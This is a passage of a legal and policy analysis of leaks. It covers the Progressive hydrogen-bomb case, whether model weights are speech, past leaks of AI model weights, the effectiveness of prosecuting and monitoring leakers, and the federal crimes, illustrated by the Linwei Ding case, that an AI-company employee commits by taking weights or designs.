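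In a separate leak investigation, a federal appeals court reviewed an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over 18 months of journalists' records. Fewer than 5% of the nearly 1,000 stories the journalists published in that time appeared related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*. The judges told the lower court to narrow the order but refused to cancel it, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*. A well-drafted request can still expose a source, even when the journalist has committed no crime.

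### The hydrogen bomb article

The Pentagon Papers were a history of decisions about a war. The closest American case to a technical leak began in February 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy a draft article to fact-check. The article, by the freelance writer Howard Morland, described how a hydrogen bomb works, including how the explosion of a smaller atomic bomb sets off a separate fusion stage. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was an illusion that kept citizens out of the debate.

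Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is secret by law from the moment it exists. They offered to help rewrite those passages so the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, said in an affidavit that the public literature did not contain the design Morland described. Warren agreed that some of the concepts were new to the public. He thought even the published facts had taken skill to find and combine, so the article could reveal more than its scattered sources.

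Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from the article, because a bomb also needs a large industry and many scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed.

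He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why readers needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He thought the Pentagon Papers case was different because the documents were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act was involved.

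The obvious weakness in Warren's comparison of risks is that he never estimated how likely the catastrophe was. If a bad enough outcome always outweighs free speech, a government need only describe one to block publication. His point about public debate is stronger, because Morland could have argued that secrecy was failing without explaining the design.

The judge offered to appoint mediators, hoping to avoid a precedent, but the parties did not agree and the injunction took effect. While the magazine appealed, a researcher found government reports with similar details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in California, but on September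 16 the *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day.

*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed on October 1. *The Progressive* published the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, argues that Warren's opinion still offers a precedent, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and no higher court reviewed this one.

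The appeal might have decided whether the government can silence someone who worked out a secret without access to classified files, and whether speeding up a foreign weapons programme counts as "immediate" harm. The second claim is hard to argue if the programme still needs years of work. Warren concluded that he could have issued the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. If another court agreed, the government could ask it to block publication of technical information about AI that no secrecy statute covers, but the government would have to prove the danger in each case.

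### Is computer code speech?

Morland's article was plainly speech, whereas model weights are a computer file. American courts have considered whether such files are speech mostly in disputes about encryption and DVDs.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. The government treated encryption software as something like a weapon and required a licence to export it, and posting it online counted as export. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the full court never decided the case.

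Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts must also consider what code does when it runs, and that national security may justify some limits.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York upheld an order requiring Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, to take down a program he had posted. The program, DeCSS, unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. The court treated it as speech, even in the machine-readable form that few people can follow, but allowed the order because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed. Such a law must serve a substantial government interest without restricting much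 more speech than necessary, which is a far easier test for the government to meet than the one in the Pentagon Papers case.

The best argument for extending this protection to weights starts from *Corley*. If a file that only a machine can easily read counts as speech, then weights are not excluded just because nobody can read billions of numbers. Researchers also publish weights so that others can examine how a model works and repeat experiments, which is communication in an ordinary sense.

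On the other side, a programmer chooses each line of source code, whereas training produces weights automatically. Nearly everyone who downloads weights wants to run the model, and learns little about anybody's ideas from the numbers. *Bernstein* and *Junger* relied on programmers reading each other's code, so they fit a developer's training code much better than the weights it produces.

Courts have not settled whether model weights are protected speech, and protection might make less difference than either side hopes. If a court followed *Corley*, a narrow law against distributing weights with dangerous abilities could survive even if weights were speech. A ban on publishing all large models would be harder to defend, because it would also stop developers from sharing harmless models of their own. An employee who posts the company's weights has a weaker claim than either the developer or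 a later recipient, because the employee took someone else's file and broke a promise.

In a later DVD case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's highest court held that a company can use trade secret law against someone who merely reposts a leaked program, provided the secret is genuine. The court reasoned that the technical details added nothing to public debate. In 2004, however, a lower court lifted the order against Andrew Bunner because the program, DeCSS, had spread so widely by the time he posted it that there was probably no secret left to protect.

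### What happened when weights escaped

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to pass them on. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. In a torrent, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

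Meta sent takedown notices to websites. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed a script that downloaded the weights, but this didn't remove the copies already on people's computers. The notices relied on copyright, which is doubtful for weights because American copyright law protects human authorship. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smaller versions of the model on an ordinary laptop.

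Meta defended its release policy as balancing responsibility and openness. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, criticised the company for doing too little to prevent the leak. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The leak had shown that many developers wanted such a model, but Meta already favoured open research, so it is hard to tell how much the leak influenced the decision.

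The French developer Mistral, by contrast, did not publicly demand the removal of a leaked model. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and testers noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the uploader might credit the company. Other users had already copied the model and begun producing altered versions.

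Mistral gave up little by responding as Mensch did, because the model was old and the company had better ones to sell. He also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may help a company trace a file to its leaker but can't get the file back.

In July 2024 the largest version of Llama 3.1 reportedly appeared on file-sharing networks about a day before Meta published it, which did the company little harm beyond spoiling the surprise. The developers in these cases had already shared the weights outside the company or were about to release them publicly. LLaMA and miqu were also weak by the standards of late 2026, so the lack of any known disaster after they leaked is poor evidence of how much harm a leading closed model could do if it leaked. But a more capable model would be no easier to retrieve, and more people would want a copy.

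## Do punishment and monitoring reduce leaks?

A government cannot take back a leaked file, so it gains much more from preventing a leak than from punishing one afterwards. The evidence that prosecution or monitoring prevents leaks is weak. US figures up to 2020 suggest that at most about 3% of leaks reported to prosecutors led to charges. Leakers are easier to trace now, but nobody can count the people who considered leaking and decided against it.

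### How many leaks lead to charges

When classified information appears in the press, the agency it came from can send the Justice Department a "crimes report", or referral, and the department decides whether to investigate. It has released these yearly totals under the Freedom of Information Act:

| Year | Referrals | Year | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44 | 2015 | 18 |
| 2010 | 33 | 2016 | 37 |
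| 2011 | 41 | 2017 | 120 |
| 2012 | 46 | 2018 | 88 |
| 2013 | 55 | 2019 | 71 |
| 2014 | 41 | 2020 | 55 |

The Federation of American Scientists published the totals up to 2015 and added later ones in *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) and a 2019 note. The 2019 total comes from The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021), and the 2020 total comes from a Justice Department letter (Mallory, 2023).

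*FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (Aftergood, 2010) gives the fullest account of what happened after agencies referred leaks for investigation. From 2005 to 2009, agencies made 183 referrals, and the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Prosecutors had charged none of them when the FBI reported to Congress, but Thomas Drake was indicted soon afterwards. If Drake was one of the 14, as Aftergood presumed, about 0.5% of referrals (one of 183) led to an indictment.

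For later years, the prosecution rate has to be estimated from separate counts. Agencies made 315 referrals from 2009 to 2016. In the Obama years, eight people were charged or convicted under the Espionage Act for leaking, according to KEDT's *Once Reserved For Spies, Espionage Act Now Used Against Suspected Leakers* (2017). That is equal to about 2.5% of the number of referrals. From 2017 to 2020 there were 334 referrals, and The Intercept found four prosecutions that seemed to match some of them, or about 1%. Its list leaves out some cases, such as Joshua Schulte's.

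These percentages are rough. Cases take years, so charges under one president often concern leaks under another. One article can also produce several referrals, which makes a leaker's risk higher than the risk per referral. But agencies don't report every leak, which lowers the risk. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) included leaks that officials had documented in other ways and put the historic indictment rate below 0.3%.

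Someone who leaks repeatedly runs a greater risk of being charged. If each leak carried an independent 2.5% chance of charges, the chance of being charged at least once over twenty leaks would be about 40%.

The FBI said the numbers were low mainly because referrals usually failed to identify everyone who had access to the information. The Justice Department also asks the referring agency whether the published material is accurate and whether it could be declassified for a trial. Investigating a leak can therefore confirm a news story, and more secrets can come out if the case is prosecuted.

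Tracing leakers has become much easier. Mark Zaid, the lawyer whose clearance the Trump administration revoked, told KEDT that when he began representing suspected leakers in the mid-1990s, the government could never catch them. In 2017 the FBI arrested Reality Winner two days after learning of the leak. The affidavit against Ian Brinksman cites phone records, database logs and badge swipes, according to *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The old percentages probably understate leakers' risk today, but *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves* (Gosztola, 2026) points out that the number of referrals since 2025 is unknown.

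### Did leaks fall when prosecutions rose?

Prosecutors hope that punishment will reduce leaks. The Intercept (2021) reports that the Justice Department stressed its wish to "deter" leaks in its 2019 indictment of Henry Kyle Frese, a military intelligence analyst. When a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, an FBI official said the charges sent "a clear message to all clearance holders", according to EIN Presswire.

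Leak referrals fell from 55 in 2013 to 18 in 2015, after Chelsea Manning and several others had gone to prison. Their punishment may have deterred leaks, or agencies may have reported fewer of them. In 2013, after an outcry over the seizure of Associated Press phone records, the attorney general said his department would explore ways for intelligence agencies to deal with leaks themselves, for example by withdrawing clearances.

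The jump to 120 in 2017 is also hard to interpret. The CIA made 75 of those referrals, and The Intercept found that only 41% came in the same year that the agency opened its file on the leak, compared with 93% over the previous decade, so about 44 were old cases. Without these, the 2017 total is about 76, which is lower than the 2018 total, and most of the steep fall from 2017 to 2019 disappears. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department until early 2018, also thought that White House pressure had produced more weak referrals. The totals depend on how readily agencies report leaks as well as on how many leaks there are.

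Leaks can also subside without prosecution. In the late 1990s, the *Washington Times* reporter Bill Gertz published top-secret material every few days. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the leaks eventually diminished although nobody was arrested. If the FBI had caught one of the sources, officials would probably have credited the arrest for the decline.

Recent cases show at most that publicity about arrests doesn't deter everyone. Prosecutors accuse Brinksman of leaking in 2026, the same year Perez-Lugones's arrest made national news. Other clearance holders may have read the same news and chosen not to leak.

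### Do officials want leaks to stop?

The usual explanation for weak enforcement is that leakers are hard to catch and try. Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, thinks senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them.

Tolerating some leaks helps the White House test policies in the press without the president having to take responsibility for them. An aide can give a policy to a reporter anonymously, which Pozen calls a plant, but this works only if readers can't tell plants from real leaks. If the government punished every real leak, any unpunished disclosure would look like a plant. Pozen uses "pleaks" for the many disclosures that fall somewhere between authorised and unauthorised. Tolerance also placates Congress and the press, and it lets officials discuss matters that should never have been secret. Informal penalties keep most leaking within bounds.

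His best evidence is that agencies also seldom used administrative penalties, which need no public trial. Government auditors looked at 68 Defense Department leak investigations from 1975 to 1982 and found no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust. Investigators may have failed to find the leakers, but a case from the late 1990s is harder to explain that way. Justice Department investigators concluded that an FBI assistant director and a federal prosecutor had leaked classified information, apparently to correct misconceptions in the press. The department's leaders overruled the finding and punished neither.

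Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that Pozen underestimated the legal and technological obstacles and the political pressure on elected leaders. The rise in prosecutions since 2009 supports Sagar on this point. Cases multiplied as computers made leakers easier to trace, as one would expect if the government had wanted to prosecute more of them all along. Pozen answered that eight cases looked "more like a special operation than a war", given that leaks occur daily.

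Pozen's account better explains who gets charged. He observed that senior officials do most of the leaking, yet the cases against David Petraeus and General James Cartwright are among the very few brought against people at that level. Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters, and President Obama pardoned him before sentencing. An Obama appointee who gave classified material to the makers of *Zero Dark Thirty*, a film about the hunt for Osama bin Laden, was never indicted.

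None of the three people charged in 2026 with leaking to journalists held high office. They are Perez-Lugones, Brinksman and Courtney Williams, who had worked for a secretive military unit at Fort Bragg. Williams had described sexual harassment there to the journalist Seth Harp, according to Law Dork's *The dangers of the Trump admin targeting journalists' sources, with Heidi Kitrosser*. Prosecutors say she also gave Harp national defense information.

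James Comey, the former FBI director, is the exception. Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak* reports a complaint accusing him of disclosing national defense information in 2016. He allegedly had staff speak to a reporter to correct a story, which is close to what the Justice Department excused in the 1990s. But Comey is a well-known opponent of President Trump, whose administration has now tried three times to charge him. John Bolton was another senior critic. If officials tolerate leaks that are useful to them, it isn't surprising that the tolerance ends when a rival takes office.

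Pozen's claim that agencies rarely punish leakers has held up less well. The Pentagon fired three top officials after a leak inquiry in spring 2025, according to Axios' *Gabbard says she's referred intel leaks to the DOJ* (2025). Agencies have used polygraphs to trace even unclassified disclosures, and in July 2026 the Pentagon and the Justice Department announced a joint task force on leakers, as WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026) reported. "Permissive" no longer describes enforcement well, but Pozen's theory still helps explain why it is selective.

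### Money, conviction and the chance of being caught

Whether a threat of punishment works depends partly on what the insider wants. The best-known American data come from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center, whose database covers spies. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, used it to study 173 people between 1947 and 2007. The Washington Times (2008) reported the main motives:

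| Sole or main motive | Before 1990 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 77 | 10 |
| Ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause | 22 | 17 |

The later group contains only 37 people, some of whom had other motives. Herbig warned that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend. The database relies largely on open sources and can't include unidentified spies. It also has little information on people who leak to the press. Lists of their motives include vanity, grudges, policy fights and exposing abuse, but there are no comparable counts.

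Someone who sells secrets for money presumably wants to be free to spend it. A high chance of prison makes the sale a bad bargain, and a longer sentence makes it worse. This reasoning applies less well to a spy who feels loyal to another country.

A person who leaks from conviction and expects to be caught has already accepted the penalty. Edward Snowden revealed his identity within days of the first articles. A longer maximum sentence would probably not have stopped him, though it might have given him another reason to leave the country first.

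However, not everyone who leaks in anger is ready to go to prison. A prosecutor said that Perez-Lugones told investigators he was angry about "recent government activity", according to *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026). But he also allegedly went quiet to see whether anyone was asking questions, and he might have stopped if someone had asked early on. For such a person, the perceived chance of detection probably matters more than whether the maximum sentence is ten years or twenty, and research on ordinary crime generally supports this view.

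The FBI similarly suggested in its report to Congress that administrative action might deter leaks better than prosecution, because indictments were hard to obtain. Losing a clearance is a serious threat to someone in mid-career, but not to someone who has already decided to resign.

### What monitoring catches, and whom it suspects

The public evidence for insider-threat programmes consists mostly of individual cases, and in many of these the monitoring helped only after the leak. Logs helped investigators build a case against Brinksman, but only after articles had been appearing for months. Programmes may also prevent leaks without the public hearing about it, so these cases can't show how well they work. A better test would compare similar agencies before and after they introduced monitoring, and count the innocent employees it flagged.

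Because leakers are rare, even a monitoring system with a small error rate could put many loyal employees under suspicion. If a million people had access to secrets and 100 of them leaked in a given year, a system that flagged 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else would flag 90 leakers and about 10,000 innocent people. Real systems may be more or less accurate than this.

Broad profiles are also of little use for identifying individual spies. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* describes divided loyalty as the main motive for spying since 1990, usually among naturalised Americans with roots abroad. Millions of people fit that description, so a security officer can infer almost nothing about any one of them from a few dozen spies.

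An investigation can stall a person's career and leave them with large legal bills even if it leads to no punishment. Pozen notes that officials often suspect a leak when a reporter has merely pieced together public information.

Strict punishment may also make overclassification worse. Officials rarely suffer for classifying a harmless document, but they might for releasing a sensitive one. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the classification rules give no weight to the public's interest in a document, and that agencies commonly classify records of unlawful conduct. In 2025 an intelligence assessment about Venezuela leaked, and the government later released it. Lauren Harper, a transparency campaigner, told The Intercept (2025) that neither the leak nor the release had done any damage, and that the lack of a damage assessment from Gabbard's office helped to prove it. The missing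 assessment is weak evidence, because an agency can suffer harm without assessing it.

The damage from leaks that supposedly did the most harm is also hard to establish. John Rizzo, a former CIA lawyer, wrote that a 1995 *New York Times* story led to the death of a CIA source. The Federation of American Scientists repeated the claim, then withdrew it as unsupported. Rizzo and the CIA's general counsel at the time of the story then insisted that it was true. Without an agreed measure of harm, nobody can say how much monitoring is worth its cost.

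Monitoring and punishment may also discourage lawful complaints. A federal watchdog warned of this in 2018, according to The Intercept. In April 2026 Tulsi Gabbard asked the Justice Department to investigate the whistleblower whose 2019 complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, along with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who handled it. The documents Gabbard released contained no direct evidence of a crime, according to CBS News' *Gabbard sends criminal referrals to DOJ for whistleblower and watchdog*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted that the referral would come to nothing but would frighten future whistleblowers. Himes is a political opponent. Complaints that employees never make are also as hard to count as leaks that never happen. But the whistleblower had used the official channel, and a threat of prosecution for doing so gives other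 employees less reason to use it instead of going to a reporter.

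## What crimes does an AI employee commit by taking weights or secret designs?

An employee who takes model weights or secret designs from an American AI developer most likely commits theft of trade secrets, a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison. If the employee meant to benefit a foreign government, the crime is economic espionage and the maximum is 15 years. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. They fit the sale of weights quite well, but an employee who posts weights online on principle might not be guilty of either.

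The best-known prosecution so far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury convicted him of espionage and theft in January 2026. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions and sentenced him to just under a year in prison for theft.

### What prosecutors must prove

Both offences require a trade secret. Any technical or business information can qualify, however the owner stores it, if it meets the statute's two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, such as taking apart a product they have bought.

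The weights of a closed model easily meet trade secret law's value requirement, and source code and training methods usually do too. An evaluation showing that a model is dangerous is less likely to qualify. Its release might embarrass the company and drive away customers, but the value has to come from what someone else could gain by knowing it. Test questions and answer keys are closer to ordinary trade secrets, because a rival could train on them.

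The employee must then knowingly take, copy, download, send or receive the secret without authorisation. Copying a file is enough, even if nobody opens it. Attempts also count. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), an appeals court held that prosecutors charging an attempt need only show that the accused believed the information was a trade secret. The FBI can therefore run a sting without handing over a real trade secret.

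The two offences differ mainly in who is supposed to benefit:

| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | A foreign government, its agent, or an organisation it substantially owns, controls or sponsors | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any kind, according to a House committee report on the bill | Economic |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent or knowledge | Intent |
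| Harm to the owner | Not required | Intent or knowledge that the offence will injure the owner |
| Link to commerce | Not required | The secret relates to a product or service used, or meant for use, in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Many reports use smaller figures. The original indictment mentioned more than 500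 files, and the trial evidence concerned more than 2,000 pages, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A reader would learn a lot from them about building machines to train large models, but would not get a model to run.

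Soon after the copying began, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that one of Zhisuan's documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern allegedly used his Google identity card to make him appear to be at the office.

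Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Google found out in December 2023, when it learned that Ding had given a public presentation to potential investors at a Chinese technology conference. Google cut off his network access. That month, Ding also downloaded the documents from the cloud account to his personal laptop.

The jury took only three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had sorted the material into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of espionage for each. But Ding's lawyers pointed out, in a motion described in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproved. The other 15 were apparently enough to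 support a conviction in every category.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

Before the trial, Ding argued that section 1831 could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News Service reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute does not require any such involvement. An employee who steals on his own initiative, hoping to help a foreign government, can therefore be guilty even if that government does not know about him.

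The espionage case failed because the best evidence of Ding's intent came after the charged theft. Prosecutors treated the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023 as the theft, but their best evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did months later. Prosecutors pointed to the download in December 2023, when Ding's plans were clearer. The judge replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. Ding's own lawyer said a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

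On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. The judge wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The *AI Security Priorities* agenda's description of a Google engineer convicted of stealing for China's benefit is therefore out of date.

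Part of the ruling concerns a mistake in how prosecutors presented one case, which they can avoid next time, but the ruling also shows a lasting difficulty with section 1831. As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes, a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. Officials may be right to worry that the state will eventually get whatever a Chinese start-up has, but a jury needs evidence of what this employee intended or knew when he copied the files.

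*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reported that prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, while Ding asked for home confinement. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000.

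Ding's prison term is short compared with the statutory maximum, but it exceeds the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, so such a low range suggests that prosecutors had not persuaded him that the loss was large. Stealing weights might lead to a much longer sentence, because prosecutors could point to what the company spent on training.

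Ding has appealed his conviction, and the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated, Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that it said had funded Zhisuan, and on three affiliates. It used a 2023 law against trade secret theft that does not require it to prove its case to a jury. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

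### How poor security weakens a company's case

Ding's lawyers mainly argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to The Straits Times. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that they also told the jury prosecutors had no evidence that he intended to use the documents for his start-up or the Chinese government. The trade-secret argument matters to any AI developer because it can lead a jury to ask how well the company guarded its files.

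The law requires a company to take only reasonable measures to protect a secret. Courts usually consider whether employees signed confidentiality agreements, who could open the files, whether the company labelled them, and whether it monitored copying and asked departing staff to return what they had. A design can remain a secret even when many employees have access to it, since engineers have to share designs to do their work and have all promised not to pass them on. But when a company lets its whole workforce read a document, it is harder to argue that the document was closely guarded.

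Jurors give no reasons, so it is unclear whether the claims over the 97 alleged secrets failed because Google protected them poorly, because the information was already public, or for another reason. In June, Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts, so Google's security was good enough for at least some of the material.

An internal warning that a company ignored can help someone accused of stealing its secrets. In a case about OpenAI's secrets, for example, a defence lawyer would want the jury to read the emails, seen by The New York Times, in which employees warned executives about weak monitoring.

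The rule probably protects weights better than ideas. A company can keep weights on a few servers and let very few people copy them, though this is less convenient. It can't easily do the same with a training method that hundreds of researchers use every day. If a case depends on an unlabelled design document in a shared folder, the company may lose even though it protected its weights well.

### Does posting weights out of conviction count?

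An employee who posts weights online on principle, for no money, is harder to convict than one who sells them. The weights are still a trade secret when the employee takes them, and the employee surely knows that posting them will injure the company, which sells access to the model.

Economic benefit is the difficult part of section 1832. The benefit can go to anyone except the owner, and prosecutors would point out that start-ups all over the world would save money by using the weights. The employee would reply that the purpose was political and that other people's savings were a side effect. The wording helps the employee, because the statute requires intent for the economic benefit but only knowledge for the injury to the owner. The Justice Department accepts in its manual on intellectual property crimes that section 1832 does not cover someone who doesn't intend anyone to gain economically.

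Proof of the intended benefit would depend largely on what the employee wrote. A message inviting small companies to build products on the model would be strong evidence of it, but one asking researchers to check the model for hidden dangers would not.

In 2003 prosecutors used section 1832 to charge someone in a roughly similar position. Igor Serebryany, a student, had sent secret documents about the satellite company DirecTV's access cards to websites for people who pirated its channels. He had reportedly not sought any money. Serebryany pleaded guilty and received probation, so no court had to decide whether helping other people watch television for free counted as an economic benefit. An economic benefit is easier to see in his case than in that of someone who leaks weights or designs because they want public control of AI.

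Section 1831 might be the greater threat to an idealist. Knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government is enough, and the benefit need not be economic. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who posts a leading model publicly knows that foreign states will use it. The defence would answer that knowing a state *might* benefit is different from knowing it *will*, and that the prosecutors' reading would turn almost any online leak of valuable technology into espionage. The defence argument seems stronger, particularly after Ding, where the judge insisted on evidence of the accused's state of mind towards the Chinese government at the time of the copying. But the prosecutors' inference would not be absurd if the model were sufficiently capable.

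Congress has closed a similar gap in copyright law. In 1994 a judge dismissed a fraud charge against David LaMacchia, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who ran a site where people exchanged commercial software for free. He made no profit, and criminal copyright law then required a profit motive. In 1997 Congress removed that requirement for copying above a low value threshold, but it has not made a similar change to section 1832. Copyright could therefore help prosecutors against an employee who posts source code, but it would be much less useful for weights, which may have no human author.

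State law may fill some of the gap. Many leading AI developers are headquartered in California, where it is theft to take a trade secret with intent to use it or let someone else use it. California's law does not mention economic benefit, so an employee who posts weights for others to run would have a harder time arguing that the law does not apply.

### Computer fraud after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that employees do not exceed authorised access merely by breaking their employer's rules on the use of information they are entitled to obtain. Before that ruling, the Act had seemed convenient for prosecuting insiders who copied files to sell, because they were breaking such rules.

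Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a licence plate database that he was entitled to use for police work. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, so using permitted access for a bad reason does not count.

An engineer whose job includes handling weights therefore does not violate this part of the Act simply by copying them for a foreign buyer, but one who uses a colleague's password to reach the same file probably does. The Court left open whether only technical barriers make a file off limits or whether a written policy can too. A company that wants to rely on the Act would be wise to use technical barriers, which would also help show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret.

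The ruling also affects government leakers. Thomas Drake pleaded guilty to a computer charge that prosecutors would now find much harder to bring against someone who was entitled to see the material.

### Is copied code stolen property?

Another federal law, the National Stolen Property Act, forbids moving stolen "goods, wares, merchandise" worth at least $5,000 across state or national borders. Sergey Aleynikov wrote high-speed trading software at the bank Goldman Sachs. On his last day there, in 2009, before joining a start-up, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code to a server in Germany. A jury convicted him of violating both the stolen property law and section 1832, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

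In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), an appeals court in New York reversed both of Aleynikov's convictions for taking Goldman's trading code. The judges reasoned that he had not stolen any goods, because code sent over a network is intangible and Goldman still had its copy. The trade secret conviction failed because section 1832 then covered only secrets connected to products made for commerce, and Goldman used its trading system internally and never meant to sell it. That same year, Congress extended section 1832 to products and services used in commerce. Without that change, an AI company might have struggled to protect a model that it ran only for its own research. Even now, it would have to connect the model to some product or service.

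Congress did not change the stolen property law. In *United States v. Agrawal* (2013), the appeals court upheld Samarth Agrawal's conviction because he had printed a different bank's trading code and carried the paper home. By that reasoning, an engineer who takes a company hard drive containing weights has stolen goods, but one who uploads the same weights has not. This distinction is a poor measure of harm. Courts in California do not have to follow the New York decisions, but the distinction has made the stolen property law an unreliable charge for digital theft.

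After Aleynikov's victory, New York State prosecuted him under its own law against copying secret scientific material, which required a "tangible" reproduction. The state's highest court upheld his conviction in 2018, reasoning that code saved on a server takes up physical space on a drive. He received no further prison time.

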